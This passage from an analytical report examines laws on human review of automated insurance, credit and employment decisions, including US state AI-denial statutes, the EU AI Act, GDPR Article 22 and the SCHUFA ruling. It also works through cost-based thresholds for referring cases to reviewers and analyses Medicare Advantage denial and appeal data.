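| Iowa | Use AI as the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade | For a denial or downgrade, a physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Make the decision and sign the reasons | AI clause 1 July 2026; reviewer rule for requests from 1 January 2027 |
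| Utah | Refuse care solely on another source's recommendation | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist who does | Exercise independent medical judgment, unless consulting a specialist | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Deny care solely on an AI system's output | A licensed or regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | Review and approve the denial | 1 January 2027, barring a referendum |
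| Indiana | Downcode solely on an automated tool's output | Any employee or contractor | Review the medical record | 1 July 2026 |

Colorado specifies the reviewer's competence but doesn't expressly require the reviewer to open the medical record. Indiana requires someone to open the record, but that person could be a clerk. A Louisiana bill would have combined both requirements by calling for a signature from a licensed physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record". The bill died in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

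Colorado's rule can be met by a person in what Mills calls the approver role. Iowa's wording requires the specialist to make the decision, which is closer to Mills's consultant role. Iowa therefore gives the stroke patient from the nursing example stronger protection, at least on paper. However, Iowa's reviewer rule excludes long-term care insurance, so she would lose this protection if that kind of policy covered her nursing.

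Colorado and Utah also limit their reviewer rules to refusals on clinical grounds. An insurer's software can presumably still refuse a request without a reviewer if it finds that the policy has lapsed, and that refusal may be just as wrong and as harmful to the patient as a clinical one. None of the five laws covers motor or household claims.

Washington State has gone further on disclosure by requiring insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI aided, according to the National Law Review. The figure will show how common AI is in these decisions, but regulators would need to compare it with appeal results before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

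### Types of decision under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand and override its output, and stop the system. The firm that uses it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties do not reserve the decision to a person, so a lender could meet them and still let the system decline most applicants automatically. Data protection law largely determines whether a person must look at the individual case.

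The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 clarify which AI systems count as high-risk, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains what they mean for banks and insurers. A credit-scoring model for consumer loans or mortgages is high-risk whether the lender built it or bought it. A system that only sets the price of a loan is not high-risk unless the lender combines it with credit scoring in one integrated process. In life and health insurance, however, a system used only for pricing is high-risk.

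The high-risk list also treats fraud detection unevenly. It excludes a lender's system whose main purpose is detecting fraud, even if the system would otherwise count as credit scoring. Life and health insurers have no such exclusion, so a system that assesses applicants and also looks for fraud remains high-risk unless the fraud function is really a separate system with its own purpose. Anti-money-laundering systems are normally off the list too. A bank can therefore close a customer's account based on a system to which none of the high-risk duties apply, although the authority table in the previous section puts that decision at level 4.

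The largest gap is in claims. William Fry notes that the draft guidelines place claims management outside the life and health insurance category. The AI Act's high-risk duties therefore apply to the system that decides whether to insure the stroke patient and what to charge her, but this category does not cover the system that refuses her nursing care. The American states have done nearly the reverse. A scale based on harm to the patient seems unlikely to produce either result, and the difference probably reflects which abuses each legislature had heard about.

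A system within a listed area can also avoid being classified as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the candidates would not, because the Act classifies any listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. This rule is useful in hiring, where a ranking can amount to a rejection.

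Classification depends mainly on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a buyer can know a product's status before using it. This also gives providers a reason to describe a product narrowly, although the draft guidelines limit the benefit by treating a broad system as high-risk if any of its intended functions is on the list.

### How much of the decision the machine made

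Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. The conditions are tighter for health data.

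In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a system's output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

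The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that applicants would have no effective protection if only the lender's step counted, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score, and the agency, which could, would not have to explain it to them under these rules.

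Under the judgment, a firm has to ask where the outcome is determined, not only who signs. The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and one would be difficult to choose. If a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may be following the score without thinking, or they may have read every file and found the score right in 97 cases. The case concerned credit scores, but a court could extend similar reasoning to a recruiter who never reads past the twentieth name on a ranked list.

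The UK has since moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions, as long as the firm tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For an ordinary loan refusal, the applicant's main protection now comes after the decision. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't exempt it from these rules.

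A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to fire or discipline workers, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If employers rely on the system "primarily", a human must corroborate its output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. That article gives the law's start date as 1 July 2027, but the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January.

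In an example from the latter article, a system analyses timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline her based on the flag. The protection works here because the file records her leave. If a system gives an employee a low "productivity" score and the only other evidence is a manager's evaluation based on the same score, the reviewer may corroborate an error.

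An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the enacted law requires corroboration. The change may matter because a reviewer who corroborates starts from the machine's answer and looks for support, instead of trying to find out what happened. The statute also doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers will have to guess when the duty begins.

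The law does not cover hiring. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered almost every employment decision (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Newsom objected that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*) and argued that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency already dealt with part of the problem.

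Those rules cover hiring as well as lending, and their main duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal descriptions of a real review, and a firm could use it as an internal standard even where the rules don't apply. California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so the rules will probably affect employers more than lenders.

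Colorado's law applies at the lowest level of machine involvement but requires less. The state's general AI law of 2024 never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It protects job applicants, among others, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, stresses that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can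 enforce the law.

Reconsideration also comes too late to prevent some harms. For example, a candidate may be reconsidered only after the employer has filled the post. Under the FSB's list of oversight forms, a right to reconsideration is contestability rather than a human in the loop.

Connecticut has its own act, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act. *AI law is live in nine days* (Cueto, 2026), an article for insurance brokers with clients in the state, counts down from 22 September, which implies that the act was due to take effect on 1 October 2026.

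### Guidance from supervisors

Financial supervisors mostly let firms set the thresholds. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin that many states have since issued. It asks insurers for a written AI programme with controls that match the risk of harm to consumers. One factor in judging that risk is how far humans take part in the final decision. This has the same weakness as Jersey's materiality ladder, since adding a reviewer can make a use look less risky.

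New York's July 2024 insurance circular covers underwriting and pricing. Insurers must test their systems for unfair discrimination and give specific reasons for an adverse decision, and they can't cite a vendor's trade secrets to excuse a vague explanation. The circular doesn't require a person to make the decision, but the duty to give specific reasons limits what an insurer can sensibly automate, because an insurer whose model yields no reasons can't meet that duty without further work.

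EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 covers insurance AI that the AI Act neither prohibits nor lists as high-risk. That includes most claims systems and most motor and household underwriting, which makes the opinion more relevant to everyday claims than the Act. The opinion calls for human oversight in proportion to the risk, among other controls, and leaves each insurer to work out what this means for a given decision.

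The 2026 model-risk guidance for US banks sets detailed expectations for conventional models, such as those used for credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that collects an applicant's documents, queries the scoring model and drafts the refusal, although other banking and consumer law still applies to that agent.

### The argument over bright lines

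A bright-line rule reserves a class of decision to a person whatever the model's accuracy or the sum at stake. Colorado's legislature justified its health insurance law partly by accountability. Its declaration calls for qualified clinicians to make coverage decisions, particularly denials, and to be accountable for them. A practical argument seems stronger. An insurance examiner can check whether a clinician signed a refusal before it went out without estimating the harm from errors or understanding the model. Otherwise the insurer, which saves money when it refuses a valid claim, would make those estimates itself. A bright line also works where nobody would discover the error, because it doesn't depend on measured error rates.

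The signature, though, is the easiest thing for the examiner to check. Suppose an insurer's system proposes 2,000 refusals a week, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. The insurer needs 500 hours of review a week, or 12.5 clinicians working 40 hours each. If it employs only four, they have less than five minutes per file but can still sign every refusal. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July 2026, could permit this. It would require a qualified professional to review each determination, but Mondaq notes that it would neither require independent judgment nor forbid reliance on the AI's output.

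Regulators can detect reviewers who approve refusals without checking them if they look at enough files, but this becomes harder as the system gets more accurate. If 95% of the proposed refusals are right, a reviewer who catches every error will agree with the system about 95% of the time. In a sample of 40 files, she has a 13% chance of agreeing with all of them, so full agreement is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking. In 100 files the chance falls to 0.6%, and regulators would have reason to question a reviewer who never disagreed. But at 99% accuracy, even a perfect reviewer would agree with all 100 files more than a third of the time.

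Bright-line rules also give firms an incentive to reach the same result another way. An insurer that can't refuse care automatically may let its system request more records repeatedly until the patient gives up. Iowa anticipated some of this by including "delay" and "downgrade" in its AI clause, although its specialist rule covers only denials and downgrades. In lending, a separate pricing system that uses a credit score can stay off the EU's high-risk list even if it quotes an interest rate the applicant can't afford.

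A more basic limitation of rules based on the direction of the outcome is that they treat approval as safe. This is a reasonable assumption for most medical care, but a poor one for suspicious payments or loans the borrower can't afford. Other laws, including those on money laundering, deal with some wrong approvals. The health insurance statutes were not written to do so, which makes their structure a poor model for a bank. Indiana's statute is a partial exception because it also bars healthcare providers from submitting a claim with an automated tool unless a person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. This may prevent some inflated bills from reaching the insurer.

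Reserving individual decisions to a person also does little about small errors repeated across thousands of files. Indiana's law helps here too by letting providers appeal similar downcoded claims in batches and giving them at least 180 days to do so. A practice that lost $40 on each of 300 visits is unlikely to file 300 separate appeals, but it might well file one for $12,000.

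## How is a threshold computed from the cost of errors?

If no statute requires a person to make the decision, the firm has to choose the error probability at which a case goes to a person for review. It can calculate this threshold from the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. The calculation works for any decision-maker, human or machine, and most of the mathematics predates today's AI systems.

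Suppose an insurer's system proposes to pay a $2,000 claim for water damage. Call the probability that the proposal is wrong r, the error cost L and the review cost h. If the system pays without a check, the average loss over many such claims is r × L. If a handler checks each claim and always finds the right answer, the insurer spends h every time and loses nothing else. Review is cheaper when:

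r × L > h, which is the same as r > h ÷ L

If a check costs $40 (h) and a mistake costs $2,000 (L), the threshold is a 2% chance of error. A claim with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of $20, so checking it costs $20 more than it saves. At 5%, the expected loss is $100 and the check saves a net $60. If a mistake costs $20,000, as a wrongful refusal of nursing care might, the threshold falls to 0.2%. On a calibrated score, the system's confidence would have to be at least 98% to complete the payment without a check, and at least 99.8% to complete the refusal.

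The review cost includes delay as well as staff time. If a bank holds a house deposit on the day of the purchase, an hour's wait may cost the buyer far more than the analyst's $40, and the threshold should rise accordingly.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the rule for machines that recognise patterns. "Reject" here means that the machine declines to classify a case, not that an application fails. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the more general principle that a system should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even when that means acting against the more likely answer. For example, a bank can sensibly stop a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

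*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold for each payment at the cost of investigating it divided by its amount. If an investigation costs €10, a €1,000 payment is worth investigating when the chance of fraud is above 1%, and a €20 payment only when it is above 50%. On data from a large bank, the model that saved the most money had the worst F1 score, a common measure of classification quality that ignores payment amounts.

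### Every threshold implies a price

The formula also gives the cost of error that an existing threshold implies. A firm that requires a score of 95% accepts a 5% chance of error. If a check costs $40, the firm is acting as if a mistake costs $800, though it may never have discussed that figure. An $800 cost is too high for a $300 windscreen claim and far too low for a nursing care claim.

A target error rate also implies how much worse one kind of error is than another. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, studied bank account applications, where the target was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting 5% of honest applicants. They calculated that this target makes wrongly rejecting an honest applicant 0.057 times as costly as accepting a fraudster, so 17 to 18 wrong rejections count as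 much as one accepted fraudster. I don't think many managers who approve a 5% target would recognise that ratio as their own view.

Some firms can't state the review cost and the harm from an error in the same units, for instance staff hours and a patient's lost recovery. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that such a firm can instead cap the average error cost among automatic decisions, or fix the share of cases it wants to automate. They prove that both approaches lead to the same form of rule as comparing the two costs directly, in which the system refers a case for review when its expected error cost exceeds a threshold. The firm doesn't have to put a value on the harm at the start, but anyone who knows the review cost can still work out the implied value from the threshold.

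### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Let q be the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, w the share of correct proposals that she wrongly reverses, and M the cost of each wrong reversal. Review then saves r × q × L on average, and costs h plus the damage from wrong reversals. It is worthwhile when:

r × q × L > h + (1 − r) × w × M

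Solving for r gives the threshold:

r > (h + w × M) ÷ (q × L + w × M)

Suppose the handler catches half the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct payments, and that either kind of mistake costs $2,000. The threshold is then $80 ÷ $1,040, or about 7.7%, nearly four times the threshold for a perfect reviewer.

In a batch of 1,000 claims at the old threshold of 2%, for example, the system is wrong on 20. The handler catches ten of these errors, which saves $20,000, but she also refuses about 20 of the 980 valid claims, which costs $39,200. At this error rate, her review makes the outcome $19,200 worse, in addition to the $40,000 the insurer spends on the checks.

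*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest review cost at which sending ambiguous cases to people still saves money. In the notation used here, that cost per case is r × q × L − (1 − r) × w × M. For the claims at 2%, it is about minus $19.

| Reviewer | Threshold if either mistake costs $2,000 | Threshold if either mistake costs $20,000 |
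|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 0.2% |
| Catches half the errors, reverses nothing wrongly | 4% | 0.4% |
| Catches every error, wrongly reverses 2% of correct proposals | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Catches half, wrongly reverses 2% | 7.7% | 4.2% |

Raising the stakes tenfold cuts the perfect reviewer's threshold to a tenth but cuts the threshold in the last row by less than half. When the stakes are high, the $40 hardly matters and the threshold depends mostly on the reviewer's own mistakes. However large L and M become together, the threshold never falls below w ÷ (q + w), which is about 3.8% here. It can be lower if a wrong reversal costs much less than the error it was meant to prevent. If wrongly refusing nursing care costs $20,000 and wrongly paying for it costs $2,000, the same mediocre reviewer's threshold is about 0.8%.

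Taken literally, the formula leads to more automation when reviewers are bad. It only compares the system with the available reviewer, and both may be unacceptable. At a 7% chance of error, the insurer loses $140 on the average water-damage claim, but the formula still leads to no review because this reviewer would make things worse.

Better review often saves more money, even when it takes longer. Suppose a handler given twice as long, at $80 a claim, catches 90% of errors and wrongly reverses only 0.5% of correct payments. The threshold falls to about 5%. For claims with a 10% chance of error, the quick check saves $24 per claim after costs, and the slower one saves $91. An insurer that measured only minutes per file would choose the quick check, even though it saves less.

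If review can't be improved, the firm may do better to have someone decide the claim from the start. Suppose this costs $120 a claim and the handler gets 1% of claims wrong, which brings the total to $140 a claim. This is cheaper than automatic payment when the chance of error is above 7%, just below the point at which the quick check becomes worthwhile. In this example the quick check is never the cheapest option, though it may be the closest to ordinary practice. The figures for q and w here are only illustrations, and how often reviewers catch errors has to be measured.

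The same arithmetic determines which cases go first when reviewers are short of time. If the reviewer catches every error, a $40 check on a case with a 30% chance of a $500 error saves an expected $110 after the cost of the check. The same check on a case with a 3% chance of a $20,000 error saves an expected $560. The second case should therefore be reviewed first, but a queue sorted by the model's uncertainty would put it after the first.

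### A separate threshold for each direction of error

A wrong payment and a wrong refusal seldom cost the same, so the same error probability can't be the threshold for both. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a hot day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert's review costs 1.

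If the classifier predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. If it predicts a hot day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.333. At a 5% chance of error, a "safe" prediction therefore goes to the expert but a "hot" one does not. The insurer in the running example also has a separate threshold for each decision, 2% for a payment that could lose $2,000 and 0.2% for a refusal that could cost a patient $20,000.

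In payment fraud, a bank can set both thresholds on one score. Suppose that releasing a fraudulent payment costs $2,000, blocking an honest one costs $100, and an analyst's check costs $40 and always gives the right answer. The bank should release payments automatically below a 2% chance of fraud and block them automatically above 60%, because the expected cost of an error at each threshold (2% of $2,000 and 40% of $100) equals the $40 cost of a check. Analysts should check everything in between. Without analysts, the bank would do best to block every payment above about 4.8%, although most payments near that score are honest, so human review here mainly protects honest customers.

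The 60% threshold depends heavily on the $100 cost of blocking an honest payment. If that cost is $1,000 because the customer misses a deadline, automatic blocking is justified only above 96%. A bank that counts only its own administrative costs, and not the customer's losses, will set the threshold too low.

Imperfect scores are another reason to set a separate threshold for each direction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, says Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates, which in practice they always are to some degree. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. This remedy fits the insurer in the earlier example, whose scores were right on average but far too high for refusals.

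### What the river experiments found

Yu and colleagues tested several rules on 1,208 days of river data from 2015 onwards. The classifier was right on 92.7% of days. At its default setting, it cost about 2.6 units a day, inferred from the savings they report. Adjusting its automatic threshold for the unequal costs cut this to 0.596 without any human review. A version of Chow's rule, which sent 31% of days to a perfect simulated expert, cost 0.416. Most of the savings came from adjusting the threshold rather than from adding the expert.

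More review did not reliably lower the cost. Two hand-made rules that sent 55% and 75% of days to the expert cost 0.814 and 1.244, both more than the automatic threshold with no expert. The study's own method, which estimated the chance of error from six groups of signals, ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than plain confidence did. But it cost 0.567, more than Chow's rule, because it had to identify risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days. An insurer with a threshold of 0.2% would find this harder, since it can rarely learn the true outcome of every case.

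The simulations also confirmed that, to improve overall accuracy, a reviewer must be more accurate than the model on the cases she receives. This is harder than it sounds, because the model was right on about 93% of the days that the method sent to review. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

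These results come from one fairly easy task in another domain. A model that knew only the month was right on 94.1% of days, more often than the classifier. The 100:3:1 costs are illustrative, and the simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, whereas a claims handler probably makes more on difficult files. The experiments support the logic of separate thresholds but don't show which values are right for a claim or a loan.

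Alves and colleagues studied a task closer to the four workflows. They divided fraud alerts between a model and nine analysts, taking account of each analyst's likely errors and workload, and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But these analysts were also simulated, and the million account applications were synthetic, although modelled on real ones.

### What expected cost leaves out

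Because expected cost is an average, a threshold based on it can allow a small chance of a ruinous loss. Suppose a small bank makes 500 payments of $20 million a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going to the wrong account for good. The expected loss is $20 per payment, half the cost of checking it, so the formula releases every payment automatically, even though one error could ruin the bank. The bank also couldn't verify the probability, because it would need about three million payments without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) makes the general point that the upper bound on risk stays above zero even after a run with no observed errors.

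The usual remedy is a size threshold that acts as a hard cap. Its cost is the money spent on checks that the formula would have skipped, minus the losses they prevent. For the bank, checking all 500 payments costs $20,000 a year and prevents an expected $10,000 of losses, so the net cost is $10,000, a small price for protection against ruin. A cap at $1,000 on ordinary claims can be expensive. If it adds checks on 50,000 claims a year with an average expected loss of $15, the insurer pays a net $1.25 million a year for protection against losses it could easily absorb.

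Lonkar applies a similar idea to system quality. When software reads a bank statement, misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 barely changes its character accuracy but makes the amount ten times larger. The proposed framework therefore sets separate limits on errors in amounts, signs and identifiers, and a good overall score can't make up for exceeding one of them. The work is theoretical, and a firm that adopted such limits would need to label many documents to check whether its system met them.

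The formula also does not account for the correlated errors described earlier, because correlation leaves the average loss unchanged. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 claims of $2,000, each with a 1% chance of error. The expected loss is $200,000 and checking every claim would cost $400,000, so under the formula the insurer would automate all of them, even if the 1% is the chance of a single flaw that would make every payment wrong.

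With such a flaw, it is well worth checking a few files, though still not every file. Having a handler examine 100 random claims before the payments go out costs $4,000 and would almost certainly reveal a flaw that affects all of them, removing nearly all of the $200,000 expected loss. The formula omits this benefit because it counts only the error in the file being reviewed. A firm should therefore review a random sample of files from below the threshold, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

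Another objection is that the formula requires all costs to be on one scale, where enough small savings can outweigh any harm. A legal right to human review is meant to prevent this. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness, but the formula still requires a common scale for them.

A firm can respect such rights by setting a minimum level of review for certain outcomes, whatever the formula gives. It can still use the formula to work out what that minimum costs. Suppose an insurer's system proposes 2,000 refusals of care a week, of which 0.1% are wrong, and each review costs $40. Reviewing every refusal costs $80,000 a week and prevents two wrongful refusals if the reviewers catch every error, or one if they catch half. At $40,000 to $80,000 for each wrongful refusal prevented, a manager will be tempted to shorten the reviews, so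 the firm has to protect the time allowed for each review as well as the requirement to review.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Elkan recommends measuring every benefit relative to the deciding agent's position before the decision. He therefore corrected a published cost table for German loans, which assigned the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so he argued that the two entries must be equal. This accounting is sound for the bank, but the two refusals are quite different for the applicants, because one of them has lost a loan she would have repaid.

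Adding everyone's losses together doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $900 boiler claim. It keeps the $900 and expects to spend $50 on complaints, so it gains $850. The policyholder loses the $900 and spends the winter without heating, which the insurer values at a further $1,100. If the insurer counts only its own gains and losses, the mistake is profitable and review is never worth its cost. If it counts both parties' gains and losses, the net loss is $1,150 and the threshold is about 3.5%. If it counts only the policyholder's, the loss is $2,000 and the threshold is 2%.

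Separate accounting means calculating a threshold for each party and reviewing a case if its probability of error exceeds either one. The insurer's gain then can't offset the policyholder's loss. But the insurer has to review all the refusals between 2% and 3.5% that the combined account would have let through, and someone has to justify the $1,100. If the policyholder's total loss were put at $4,000, the threshold would halve to 1%, yet the people who know most about a winter without heating are seldom present when the firm chooses the amount.

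## What do wrong claims decisions cost, and who bears the cost?

The examples above use an invented cost of $20,000 for wrongly refusing nursing care. The best public data for checking such a figure come from US health insurance, especially Medicare Advantage. In this program, private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, mostly those aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when it denies care. Insurers must report how many requests they deny and how many of those denials they reverse on appeal. The reports combine decisions by doctors, clerks, fixed rules and AI, and none of the national figures shows AI's contribution separately.

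### Denials and appeals

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

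KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 overturn rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage. The rate was 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

KFF calculated the 80.7% and 67% figures differently, so the drop between them is not a trend. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and all requests, while the 2025 figure covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted the 2025 results by enrolment, because insurers only had to publish percentages. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 900 of 1,000 appealed denials while the other reverses 40 of 100. Together they reverse 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65%. The six insurers differ about as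 much, from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene, so the weighting alone could produce a gap of this size.

National averages also don't show the large differences between services. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), studied requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). A companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term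 Acute Care*, found much lower overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals.

| Medicare Advantage requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Share of denials that could be wrong | Reversed denials per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% | 7 |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 21 |
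| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 84 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The 95% overturn rate attracted most of the attention, but insurers reversed four times as many denials per 1,000 requests for long-term care hospitals, because they denied far more of those requests. A firm that monitored only its overturn rate would look for problems in the wrong category.

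### How many denials were wrong?

Across all services, between about 9% and about 98% of denials were wrong, assuming that every reversal corrects a mistake and every upheld denial was right. Of every 1,000 denials, patients appeal 115, and insurers reverse about 93 of those and uphold 22. The 93 reversals give the minimum of 9%. Nobody re-examined the other 885 denials, and if all of them were wrong too, the total rises to 978, or about 98%.

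Very different error rates can produce the same published appeal figures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong and doctors are good at spotting them, so they appeal 93 of the wrong denials and only 22 of the right ones. Or suppose 807 are wrong and patients appeal at random. In both cases there are 115 appeals, and 93 succeed. The error rate is 10% in the first case and 81% in the second.

Doctors probably favor their strongest cases to some extent when they appeal, which would put the true rate of wrong denials well below the overturn rate. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't understand the letter, and their denials may be wrong just as often as appealed ones.

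Even the 9% assumes that every reversed denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents justifying the treatment. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal, the denial may have been correct on the original file. The patient still waits, and an insurer could avoid much of that delay by asking for the scan before denying the request.

Insurers may also reverse denials that they still think were right. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating falls if the reviewer overturns the denial. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review, and the inspector general has suggested that this may help explain their lower overturn rates, according to KFF. Outside review can't explain the whole pattern, because it applies equally to denials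 of care in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals, where insurers reversed 95% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively.

A random sample avoids most of these problems because it includes denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 large insurers. Billing experts checked the eligible cases, and physicians reviewed those that depended on medical need. The report estimated that 13% of prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of payment denials, which concern bills for care already given, were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own.

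The 13% is the best available estimate of the error rate, and it is close to the bottom of the range. The figure is from 2019, rests on at most 250 cases, and may not fit 2024, when insurers denied a larger share of requests. Some of the denials applied the insurer's own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the regulator's guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether it allowed those criteria. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, reports in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the inspector general plans to review a sample of case files for care after a hospital stay.

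The audit also found that the insurers corrected few of their errors. Of every 100 denied cases, 13 met the rules, and the insurers had reversed only 3 of those 13 within three months, so more than three-quarters of the wrong denials still stood.

Most of the wrong payment denials in the sample came from human mistakes or badly programmed systems. One insurer's system was supposed to send claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers to an employee, who would pick the right number. A programming error stopped these referrals, and the system chose a wrong number itself. It then denied a $108 physiotherapy claim because the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the error only when the auditors asked for the file, and it told them that 163 other payment requests might have the same problem.

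### What a wrong denial costs

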